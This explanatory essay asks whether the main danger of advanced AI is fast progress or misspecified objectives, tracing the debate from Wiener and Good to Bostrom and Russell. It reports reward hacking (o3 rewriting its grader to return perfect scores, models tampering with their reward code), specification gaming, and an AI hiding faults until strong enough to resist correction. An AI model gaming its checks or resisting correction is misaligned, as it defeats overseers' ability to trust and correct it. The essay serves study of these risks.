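# Is the Main Risk of Advanced AI the Speed of Progress or Misspecified Objectives?

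## The two dangers and what it would mean for one to be the main one

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity, such as extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People who take this possibility seriously disagree about where most of the danger comes from. Some point to the speed of progress, or pace, meaning how quickly AI capabilities and the changes they cause arrive relative to the time people need to respond. Others point to misspecified objectives, meaning that powerful systems will work towards something other than what their designers value, often because the objective leaves something out. This matters in practice because worry about pace is a reason to slow AI development, while worry about objectives is a reason to research what AI systems aim for and how to change it.

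*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), a wiki page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares the danger from pace to driving. A car's stopping distance includes the stretch it covers before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to press them. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied the same worry to current events in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its own successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. In February 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had described a similar gap between technical advances and safeguards in a statement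 carried in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

Misspecified objectives already cause small, harmless failures. In one test described in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the OpenAI model o3 had to solve a programming-contest problem. It replaced the function that graded its work with one that always returned a perfect score, then submitted a trivial program. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a task's measure without doing what the task was meant to achieve. METR, which evaluates AI models, found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on a large suite of tasks. The worry is about the same fault in a far stronger system. *The Problem*, an online briefing on extinction risk, gives the extreme version of this worry, that it would be lethally dangerous to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best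 humans in nearly every kind of thinking) with the wrong goals.

### Objectives that people write and objectives that systems learn

A system's objective is whatever its programming or training shapes its behaviour to bring about. Designers can rarely state everything they want in a form a machine can use, so they supply a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of a simulated boat race. The trainers rewarded an AI system for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks over and over.

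Proxies like this often work well enough under weak optimisation pressure, meaning that the system doesn't push the world very hard or effectively towards its objective. A clumsy boat would have picked up most of its points by following the course. A more capable one searches more widely, so it is more likely to find ways to raise the proxy without serving the real aim. Human approval has the same weakness. Carlsmith notes that ratings track good behaviour while the raters can see and understand what a system does. Once its actions become too complicated to follow, or it can deceive the raters, a high rating is much weaker evidence of good behaviour. A theorem discussed later, on attributes that an objective omits, gives conditions under which the proxy and the real aim diverge severely.

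Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. It is separate from competence. If a trading system tries to make money for its owner but loses money because it misjudges a share price, Carlsmith would call the result unintended but would not call the system misaligned, because it was pursuing the right goal. Alignment can also be partial. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), published on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that he expects better and better approximations to obedience and faithfulness, but no complete guarantee.

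The boat's trainers wrote down the wrong target, but a system can also learn a wrong objective when the target is right. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "specification gaming" for behaviour that exploits a flawed target. It uses "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where several goals fit the training data and the system learns an unintended one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) gives an example of goal misgeneralisation. A game-playing agent receives a reward if and only if it collects a coin, which is what its designers want. During training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level nearly always go together. The agent learns to go to the end of the level, and nobody notices until the coin is somewhere else.

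In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in a three-dimensional simulation. Their agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. The researchers then swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, steering skilfully round obstacles and accumulating penalties that it could observe. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This was a milder failure, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores about zero. The agent that followed the wrong bot scored much worse because it was still good at getting around.

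These faults need different repairs. Shah and colleagues also trained an agent to gather apples while dodging monsters, and it could collect shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so gathering shields made sense. In tests of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been gathering apples. Longer training episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem with no change to the reward. More training of that kind would not have corrected the boat's reward, which would still have favored going in circles. The faults can also make each other worse. DeepMind's researchers cite an experiment in which language models were rewarded for minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with the code that set their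 own reward.

People in this debate often don't distinguish the two. Its best-known thought experiment concerns an AI that turns the Earth, and then more of space, into paperclips. Many readers thought the lesson was that somebody had given a machine a foolish instruction. But according to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has since said he meant that people gave the AI some other goal and its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to humans. Most people who name objectives as the main danger mean both kinds of fault, and "wrong objective" fairly describes either.

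### What is supposed to be fast

"Speed" is at least as slippery. AI Impacts lists four versions of the claim that events could move too fast for people to control:

- AI systems act much faster than the human activity they replace.
- People develop new AI systems much faster than they developed earlier technologies of similar impact.
- AI systems produce other new technologies, weapons for example, much faster than similar ones arrived in the past.
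- Technological changes alter society much faster than they used to.

Each can be true without the others. A computer's clock can tick some two billion times a second, while a neuron fires a few hundred times at most, so a deployed system may act faster than any supervisor can, even if AI research stands still for a decade. New models could also appear every month while hospitals and courts take years to change how they work. Amodei proposes slowing the improvement of AI models, which addresses the second item directly and the last two only through it. His proposal would not change how fast systems already in use react. The later discussion of whether there will be time to correct mistakes covers the full argument from speed, including its premises and the objections to them.

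Discussions of AI development usually focus on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is called fast when this period is short. Carlsmith distinguishes speed from several ideas often associated with it. In his account, a fast takeoff can still continue earlier trends, and it need not leave one company or government far ahead of the rest. He also thinks that AI systems with wrong objectives could pose a serious risk without an especially dramatic takeoff.

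The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. (Carlsmith uses the term only for a single system that improves itself, but Amodei and many others use it more broadly.) This loop accelerates if a given proportional improvement in AI software leads to a larger proportional improvement in the next round, and slows down if the next improvement is smaller. Economists summarise this in a ratio that compares the returns to extra research effort with the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. In their model, growth accelerates without limit when the ratio exceeds 1, provided that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers and computing for experiments is not a bottleneck. DeepMind's researchers report an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are best.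 The estimates they report for other kinds of software have a median above 1, but are too uncertain to show whether the loop would accelerate.

They also point out that progress can be both smooth and sudden. They expect capabilities to rise fairly steadily with computing power, data and research effort. But if AI supplies the research effort, years' worth of it could be done in much less time. A safety team tracking capabilities against these inputs would see a familiar curve and still have very little time to act.

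Time to react matters most when a mistake cannot be undone. An outcome or a set of values is locked in when later people can no longer change it. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, gives an example in Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. If a community of simulated people lived in a virtual environment, whoever built the environment could program it to reset to an earlier state whenever the ruler or the dominant religion changed. Karnofsky finds the idea disturbing because it could make authoritarian rule last indefinitely, though the same stability could protect human rights. Either danger could cause lock-in. A wrong objective could do so if the system pursuing it resisted correction, and haste could do so if people made permanent decisions before they understood them.

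### Three meanings of "main risk"

Two people who agree on all of this may still disagree about which danger is the main one because they mean different things by "main". It can mean the danger that accounts for more of the probability of catastrophe, the one whose removal would lower that probability most, or the one where additional effort, such as another hundred researchers, would do the most good.

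In 2021, Carlsmith estimated a roughly 5% chance that AI systems with faulty objectives would seize power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. He explicitly did not address which actions might reduce the risk or how they compare with work on other issues, so someone could accept his figure and still think that the next hundred people should work on slowing AI down.

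Karnofsky's ranking combines the question of which danger is larger with the question of where effort would help more, and he is fairly open about this. He lists the speed of development and misaligned AI as separate issues and gives priority to misalignment, partly because he thinks the risk is significant. He also sees real hope of avoiding it and thinks people underrate it compared with the contest over who builds powerful AI first. Those last two are reasons to expect effort to help, and they could hold even if speed accounted for more of the danger.

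### An invented example

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the three meanings can differ. Suppose progress is either fast or slow, the objective of the most powerful AI systems is either wrong or right, and the probability of catastrophe for each combination is as follows.

| | Wrong objective | Right objective |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | 50% | 10% |
| **Slow progress** | 15% | 1% |

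These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Slow progress with a wrong objective still carries some risk, because people may notice a fault and fail to fix it. Fast progress with a right objective also carries some risk, because people can misuse well-made systems, or society may not adapt in time.

Suppose the world is in the top left cell, with both faults and a 50% chance of catastrophe. Slowing progress alone lowers that chance to 15%, a drop of 35 percentage points. Fixing the objective alone lowers it to 10%, a drop of 40 points, so the objective is narrowly the main risk on the removal meaning. But the two drops add up to 75 points, while doing both lowers the chance to 1%, a drop of only 49.

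The surplus comes from counting part of the danger twice. Of the 50 points, 1 is present with neither fault. Fast progress alone adds 9, a wrong objective alone adds 14, and the other 26 appear only when both faults occur together. Either remedy removes those 26, so they are counted once for each remedy. The overlap also prevents a clear division of the danger between the two faults. The wrong objective adds more on its own, but more than half of the total depends on both faults. Dividing the 26 equally gives 27 points to the objective and 22 to speed, but an equal split is a bookkeeping convention that the table doesn't require.

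The table alone can't show where effort should go, because that also depends on how much the effort would change the chance of success. Suppose a budget could raise either the chance of a slowdown by 10 percentage points or the chance of a right objective by 5. Spending it on slowing would remove 3.5 points of risk on average (a tenth of 35), while spending it on objectives would remove 2. The money would then be better spent on slowing, even though removing the wrong objective altogether would help more. If the two chances were swapped, it would be better spent on objectives. Karnofsky argues that every company and government has an incentive to get ahead, so moving more slowly would probably take coordinated agreements or regulation, which is one reason to doubt that a slowdown would be cheap.

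The table also treats pace and objectives as independent, which they probably are not. Barak writes that outcomes could depend heavily on how quickly alignment improves relative to capabilities and high-stakes use. Amodei wants a slowdown largely for that reason, and argues that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If slow progress in the example gives researchers an even chance of getting the objective right, the risk after slowing is halfway between 15% and 1%, or 8%. Slowing then removes 42 points instead of 35. This reverses the ranking, since fixing the objective alone removes 40 points, although 7 of the 42 points come from better objectives.

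## 1960 to 2014: from Norbert Wiener's warning to Superintelligence

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already connected the two dangers in 1960. He taught at MIT and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, disputed what he thought most of the public believed. People assumed that nothing could come out of a machine that nobody had put in, and therefore that they could always step in and change what it was doing.

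### Why a fast machine needs the right purpose

Wiener's main counterexample was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing machines scored possible moves using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. A learning machine also paused periodically to review past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games that players had won. Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could clearly beat its programmer. Arthur Samuel at IBM wrote the best-known program of this kind. He reported that it needed only 8 or 10 hours of playing time, starting with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors that might matter, but not their weights.

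Wiener accepted that people might be able to understand any such machine sooner or later, but he worried that "later" could come after the machine had finished its task. He made the same comparison with driving that AI Impacts makes. He also pointed out that people need information as well as an off switch. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles but cannot stand up because the body sends no signals about its position. Similarly, the owner of a very fast machine could be able to turn it off but not know that it was time to do so.

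His other examples concern the machine's objective. A machine built to fight a nuclear war could not learn from real ones, so its programmers would have to train it on a war game. If the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country's survival. Wiener also retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

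Wiener connected the speed of machines to the choice of their objectives in a single sentence. He wrote that if people use a machine that acts so quickly and irrevocably that they lack the information to intervene in time, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The "if" half of that sentence is about speed, and the "then" half is about purpose. A machine with a poor purpose does limited damage if people can see what is happening and stop it, and on this account even a machine that nobody can stop does no harm if its purpose is exactly right. Disaster requires both faults, as do 26 of the 50 points of risk in the earlier table. Wiener's sentence therefore doesn't favor either side in a dispute about the main danger, but it does imply that the less time people have to intervene, the more exactly they must get the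 purpose right beforehand.

The speed in question is relative. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It runs at an ordinary industrial pace, but its owner still goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Apart from how fast a machine acts, Wiener also worried about the pace of development in science as a whole. He thought science develops so slowly that an individual scientist sees only a small part of the process, and he called it naive to assume that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

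Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will and does not work by magic. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people put into a machine comes out of it. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from those by rules the programmer also specified.

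This is a good answer to anyone who fears that a machine will suddenly form desires of its own, but Wiener's war machine has no will either and simply follows rules that are wrong. Specifying how a machine derives its plans doesn't help much, because a programmer can do that without foreseeing the plans, as Samuel did when he wrote a program that learned to beat him. The passage also doesn't answer Wiener's point about time.

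Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, wrote that the later Wiener had an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation, and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. Twenty years without a disaster was reasonable evidence about the computers of those years, but weaker evidence about Wiener's warning, which applied to machines that act on a purpose faster than people can check them. The computers of 1981 rarely did that outside narrow tasks. In the same comments, Samuel approved of Wiener's statement from the early 1950s that the dangers of machines were those of human stupidity in material form. A badly chosen objective would be an example of such stupidity, so the two men agreed more than their tone suggests.

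### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking codes in the Second World War, gave speed a different meaning. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, considered what would happen if machines could design machines. His argument has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
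2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

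Quotations of the argument sometimes omit the condition at the end. The version on Bookmate keeps it, while organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* ends the sentence just before it. That omission makes the argument only about speed, dropping the point that whether people benefit from everything that follows depends on whether the first machine will help them control it.

Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the third step does not guarantee it, because machines can design better machines without the process speeding up. If each generation takes a year to design the next, and the first improvement is 20%, the next 10%, the next 5% and so on, the machines will keep improving forever but never become even one and a half times as good as the first. If every improvement is instead 20%, and the first generation takes a year and each later one half as long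 as the one before, an unlimited number of generations would fit into two years. Good's five steps are compatible with either case. The ratio of research returns discussed earlier is an attempt to find out which is closer to the truth.

Good also favored haste, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it more probable than not that this would happen in the twentieth century, which was wrong. His guess that the first one would use vast artificial neural circuitry was better. He declined to guess what principles the later machines, designed by other machines, would use. This uncertainty is a problem for his condition about docility, because people would rely on the first machine to help them control successors that they might not understand at all.

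### One system or a whole economy

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog how an intelligence explosion would go. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. Yudkowsky expected a sudden, local jump, and liked the description "a brain in a box in a basement". He thought a small team would find some deep insights and build an AI that could improve itself, and that this one AI would then overtake the rest of the world.

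Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, explained why a takeoff would be sudden by comparing it to interest on a bond. If someone spends the interest, the total received grows in a straight line, y = mt, where m is the rate of return and t is time. If they reinvest it in bonds, the growth rate is proportional to the current total, dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). He argued that roughly constant human intelligence had driven technological progress so far, so past trends were a poor guide to progress once AI did the research. He expected the improvements either to run out quickly or to "go FOOM". A takeoff slow enough for people to follow would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

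A reader later pointed out that m can take any value and that nothing in the equation separates fast from slow. Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a takeoff lasting six months or more when he had said that nobody could predict its course quantitatively. This reader added that people would do all the early work of improving AI, so the takeoff would start on human time scales.

Yudkowsky replied that human time scales cover only a narrow range of the possibilities. A processor that performs two billion steps a second takes about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. Self-improvement could need far fewer steps or far more, and he saw no reason for the number to fall between those two. This is a decent argument about a program working alone, but it's much weaker if the program has to wait for experiments, chip factories or human colleagues, since those delays make a total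 of weeks or years more likely. Yudkowsky also said that his core argument would still hold if takeoff took two years instead of a week.

Yudkowsky had other evidence for a steep climb in intelligence. Human brains have only about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains and a broadly similar design, but produce far greater abilities. He inferred that evolution hadn't run into diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, and he saw no reason for them to begin just above it, given how many obvious flaws human thinking has. Hanson didn't accept this last step. He wrote that anyone can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

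The disagreement that mattered most to both Yudkowsky and Hanson was about locality, meaning whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended mostly on architecture, the basic design of a mind. He argued that AIs with different architectures would store what they learned in forms the others couldn't read, so they would gain little by trading it, and the project with the best design could get far ahead. Hanson thought intelligence depended on content, the many small, useful pieces a system accumulates. In his view, if developers used common standards and shared content, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one firm leaving the rest behind.

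Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this large head start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

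He was also unconvinced by the mathematics of feedback. A model of two things that speed each other up can show explosive growth if it leaves everything else out, but in real economies dozens of factors develop together, and the result has nearly always been steady exponential growth. Even twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million (2^20), which he considered far too little to take over the world.

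Hanson thought history gave some reason to watch for a transition within the next century that would take several years and make economic growth 100 to 1,000 times faster. But he expected many people to take part in it, much as they had in the Industrial Revolution, which gave Edinburgh an advantage without letting it rule the world. The two of them agreed that change could be extremely fast but disagreed about how widely it would spread.

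This greatly affected how much one system's goals mattered. Hanson asked Yudkowsky which worried him more, how the winners of an AI race would treat the losers or whether the AIs would cooperate with their creators. Yudkowsky chose the AIs "without the tiniest trace of hesitation". If one AI becomes stronger than everyone else combined, nobody can bargain with it, and only its own values give it a reason to treat people as more than raw material. Its designers would have to choose the right values and then preserve them through perhaps a billion changes the AI made to itself. Yudkowsky did not think testing could solve this, because a test on a weak system doesn't reproduce the conditions the system will face when it is strong.

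In the future Hanson described, AIs would depend on customers, suppliers and courts. He compared their owners to pit bull owners, who should have to show that they can pay if their dogs hurt the neighbors. Owners and insurers would test AIs for dangerous behavior and slow development where necessary. They could still make mistakes, and Hanson thought overconfidence among project leaders was the main risk, but the harm from one AI's faulty goal would be closer in scale to a crime than to the end of civilization.

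Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs might outrun people as a group even if none outran the others, and could then agree to write humans out of their legal system. Hanson answered that AIs would need the same institutions to keep the peace among themselves and so would be reluctant to threaten them. That may be true of some institutions, but human societies have often protected property and enforced contracts for some people while denying the same rights to others, so an AI economy might be able to exclude humans without collapsing.

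Later AI fits neither picture very well. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, but training on huge quantities of text has since produced very capable language models in roughly that way. But those models came from an industry with enormous data centers and several close competitors, not from a basement. Hanson had also expected that simulations of human brains might arrive before other kinds of AI, which now looks unlikely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the case for gradual change in 2018.

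### A future without boredom

During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky remarked that "missing or distorting a single" value could make the difference between utopia and dystopia. He defended the idea in a January 2009 post, "Value Is Fragile". Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, credit him with this use of the word "fragile". In their summary of his claim, if someone modifies an accurate description of human values and then optimises the world for the modified version, the result will not be valuable by the original standard.

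The post's best-known example is boredom. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a mind with almost all human values, but without the desire to avoid doing the same thing over and over. A civilisation directed by this mind would look for the best possible experience, then replay it until the end of time, everywhere it could reach. Nobody would have to suffer, and any single moment could be wonderful, but most people would think that such a future had wasted nearly everything it might have contained.

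An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a civilisation has room for a million experiences. To humans, the best one is worth 1.01 units the first time and each of the others is worth 1, but every repeat is worth half as much as the time before. A million different experiences are then worth about a million units, while a million copies of the best one are worth 2.02, because all the repeats together add only about as much as the first. A mind without boredom values every copy at 1.01, for a total of 1.01 million. It therefore chooses the copies, which are 1% better by its own measure, and more than 99.9% of the value to humans is lost.

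Much less value is lost if repetition matters less. If every repeat kept half its original value, the million copies would be worth about 505,000 units, roughly half the original total. If variety were a bonus that made up a tenth of the total, leaving it out would lose a tenth of the value. So a missing component destroys nearly all value only if the other components depend on it. Boredom is a persuasive example because variety affects how much every other experience is worth, whereas a love of chess could vanish from the future without making music worth less. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be.

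The example also assumes a mind that optimises very strongly and that nobody can correct. People in an ordinary society would complain if they had to live through the same afternoon twice. A mind with nearly all human values ought to care about people's choices, and people would choose to do something else. Yudkowsky could reply that a mind without boredom would see no harm in creating people who never got bored and were content to repeat the afternoon. This reply works best if the mind already controls who exists, so the argument again depends on whether one system can get so far ahead that nobody can stop it.

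Another objection to the example is that any competent mind would need something like boredom, because it has to try new things to find out which are best. Yudkowsky had argued earlier the same month, in a post called "In Praise of Boredom", that such a mind would explore only for as long as it expected to learn something useful and then keep choosing the best option it had found, while humans go on wanting novelty for its own sake. He was right to distinguish the two. But exploration would stay useful for longer in a changing world, or one with rivals, so a mind that didn't value variety in itself might still produce a good deal of it, though there is no particular reason to think people would enjoy that variety.

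Hanson had raised a deeper objection the previous month. He expected human values to keep changing as civilisation developed, and saw no great tragedy in this. For example, he suggested that simulated people might be only mildly upset at dying if many recent copies of them were still alive. Yudkowsky asked what Hanson expected to be good about a future in which almost nobody shared his values. If the answer was nothing, he wrote, people should accept almost any risk to prevent that future. Hanson said he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be.

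Hanson's reply leaves the question of value open, but his objection has some merit. People in 1500 would have disapproved of much about the present, yet few of us conclude that the past five centuries destroyed nearly everything of worth. If small differences in values were always disastrous, ordinary cultural change would be too. Someone who thinks value is fragile can answer that people in 1500 and people today share a great deal, including boredom, and that the earlier people might have accepted some of the changes after reflection. Yudkowsky allowed for this by proposing that an AI should work out what humanity as a whole would agree on after reflection, rather than follow a fixed list of its programmers' favorite values.

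Hanson also doubted that values had to match at all. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists "Prefer Law to Values", a post from October 2009, among Hanson's main pieces on alignment. People already live peacefully among strangers whose aims they don't share, because the law protects them from one another. That is a good reason to care less about each AI's exact goals, as long as somebody can enforce the law against it. Later mathematical versions of fragility make some of the conditions more precise, and arguments for preserving variety also developed on other grounds.

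### How Bostrom put the arguments together

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, combined these ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The book's account of goals starts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This implies that we can't count on a sufficiently clever machine to realise that its goal is silly and adopt a better one. But the thesis only concerns what is possible, not how likely a given method of building AI is to produce a bad goal, so the case for danger needs further premises.

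Bostrom took an important idea from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives" starts with a robot that plays chess. The robot can't win any more games once it is switched off, so if it is sufficiently capable and has no other goals, it has a reason to resist. Extra computers would help it play better, so it also has a reason to acquire them. Bostrom called such aims convergent instrumental goals, because they are useful for achieving a wide range of final goals. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

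Samuel had called these subsidiary intentions, and he found them reassuring because they derive from what the programmer wants. Omohundro's argument makes them look much less safe, since very different purposes can lead to the same subsidiary aims, which can bring a machine into conflict with its programmer. How much this matters depends on the system. One with a modest task that ends tomorrow has little use for more resources, and an AI may fail to pursue something that would be useful.

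Wiener worried about machines that act too fast for people to control, but a machine that protects its present goals could be beyond control even if it acted slowly, because it would have a reason to hide a fault or prevent anyone from fixing it. Bostrom warned that an AI might behave well while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong enough to win. Slow progress would still give people more time to discover this, but they couldn't take the AI's good behavior as proof that nothing was wrong.

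Bostrom modeled the speed of an AI's improvement as the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he called recalcitrance. If the AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to its ability y, and the difficulty R stays constant, then dy/dt = y/R, which is Yudkowsky's exponential with m equal to 1/R. If the difficulty rises in proportion to ability, ability grows linearly. If the difficulty falls, growth is faster than exponential. The formula separates how much research AI can do from how much that research achieves, which people often confuse, but it doesn't show which of these cases will happen.

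Bostrom distinguished three speeds of takeoff by their length and by what people could do in the time available.

| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | Decades or centuries | Try out different responses and adapt their institutions |
| **Moderate** | Months or years | Use existing systems and plans, with little time to develop new ones |
| **Fast** | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing beyond what they had prepared in advance |

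He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely. The two-year takeoff that Yudkowsky considered sufficient for his argument would be moderate on this scale.

The length of a takeoff also affects how much a head start matters. If the leading project is six months ahead and takeoff lasts decades, its rivals will go through nearly all of it at the same time. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader will finish before anyone else begins. It could then have what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete domination of the world. This connects his account of speed to his account of goals. A fast takeoff makes it more likely that one system will determine the future, orthogonality means that system could have almost any goal, and the convergent goals give it reasons to take resources from people and stop them from interfering.

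Bostrom's case for catastrophe therefore depends on each step from one claim to the next. Hanson's objections to a local jump apply to the step about decisive advantage, and someone who accepts that step can still think that developers will get the goals right. But a gradual takeoff wouldn't completely defeat the argument, because several AIs with faulty goals could gain power together, or one could build up an advantage over years.

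In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the AI developer Goertzel (2015) took him to be arguing for heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps even restricting its development to a small group of government-approved researchers. Bostrom also proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the danger. The order in which technologies arrive is what matters, since slowing all of science equally could achieve very little if AI still came before the methods for controlling it.

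Delaying AI also carries risks, since a well-behaved superintelligence could help prevent other catastrophes. Bostrom separated risks that build up while the world remains in a dangerous state, such as the risk of nuclear war, from risks that come with a particular step, such as building superintelligence. Reaching superintelligence sooner would reduce the world's exposure to many risks of the first kind, but leave less time to prepare for the step.

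Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, tried to compare the other risks that earlier AI would remove with the risk added by having less time for safety research. It used a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophes, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. In a simple model, it spread the other 14 points evenly over 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe AI would end those risks. Getting AI a year sooner would then remove about 0.16 points of other risk. If 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, each year of research lost would add 0.125 points, so hurrying would be slightly safer.

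Small changes in the assumptions reverse this result. If the same halving needed only ten years of research, each lost year would add 0.25 points, and hurrying would be more dangerous. The result also depends on how large the AI risk is to begin with. If it were ten times all the other risks combined, a 0.12% increase in the AI risk would cancel the benefit of AI arriving a year earlier. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in the survey figures and concluded that the overall effect was unclear. The exercise still shows that someone can favor faster AI for the sake of safety, as Good did, without making an obvious mistake.

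Bostrom also described a way to lose nearly everything of value without a fast takeoff or a single ruling AI. In this scenario, digital minds do all the work in a competitive economy, and firms copy whichever minds are most productive. If conscious experience doesn't help with the work, firms that use minds without it may drive out the rest. The economy could become immensely rich and produce advanced technology with nobody there to enjoy it, which Bostrom compared to a Disneyland without children.

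Yudkowsky had imagined something similar in "Value Is Fragile", where a mind that placed no value on experience filled the future with real discoveries that nobody enjoyed. His version needed one mind with a faulty objective, while Bostrom's could arise in an economy shared among many parties, as Hanson expected, even if every firm was only trying to stay in business. Bostrom's scenario depends on whether minds without consciousness can do all the work that conscious ones do at least as cheaply, which nobody knew in 2014.

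## 2014 to 2026: what happens when an objective leaves something out

In November 2014, a few months after Bostrom's book appeared, the computer scientist Stuart Russell expressed the argument about missing values in terms of variables. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge.org, Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. He added that the outcome may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those remaining variables. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

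"Often" is the right word, because a system gains nothing by changing a variable that has no connection with its objective. The trouble starts when the variable competes with the objective for something scarce. Software that plans delivery routes purely for speed gains nothing by repainting the vans, but it will send them past people's bedrooms at 3 a.m. if the roads are emptiest then.

Russell did not want governments to slow research. In a longer extract posted by FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, he wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and that such regulation seemed infeasible and misdirected. He wanted AI researchers to change their goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. Fusion researchers treat containment as part of their job, and he thought AI researchers should treat alignment the same way.

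The boat race that Carlsmith used as an example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had assumed that the score in the game, CoastRunners, would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the agent from circling.

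### A model with a missing attribute

The boat is a single case, so it can't show how often an omission does harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) looked for conditions under which an omission is certain to do harm. In their model, a human wants to improve the world but can only do so through a robot.

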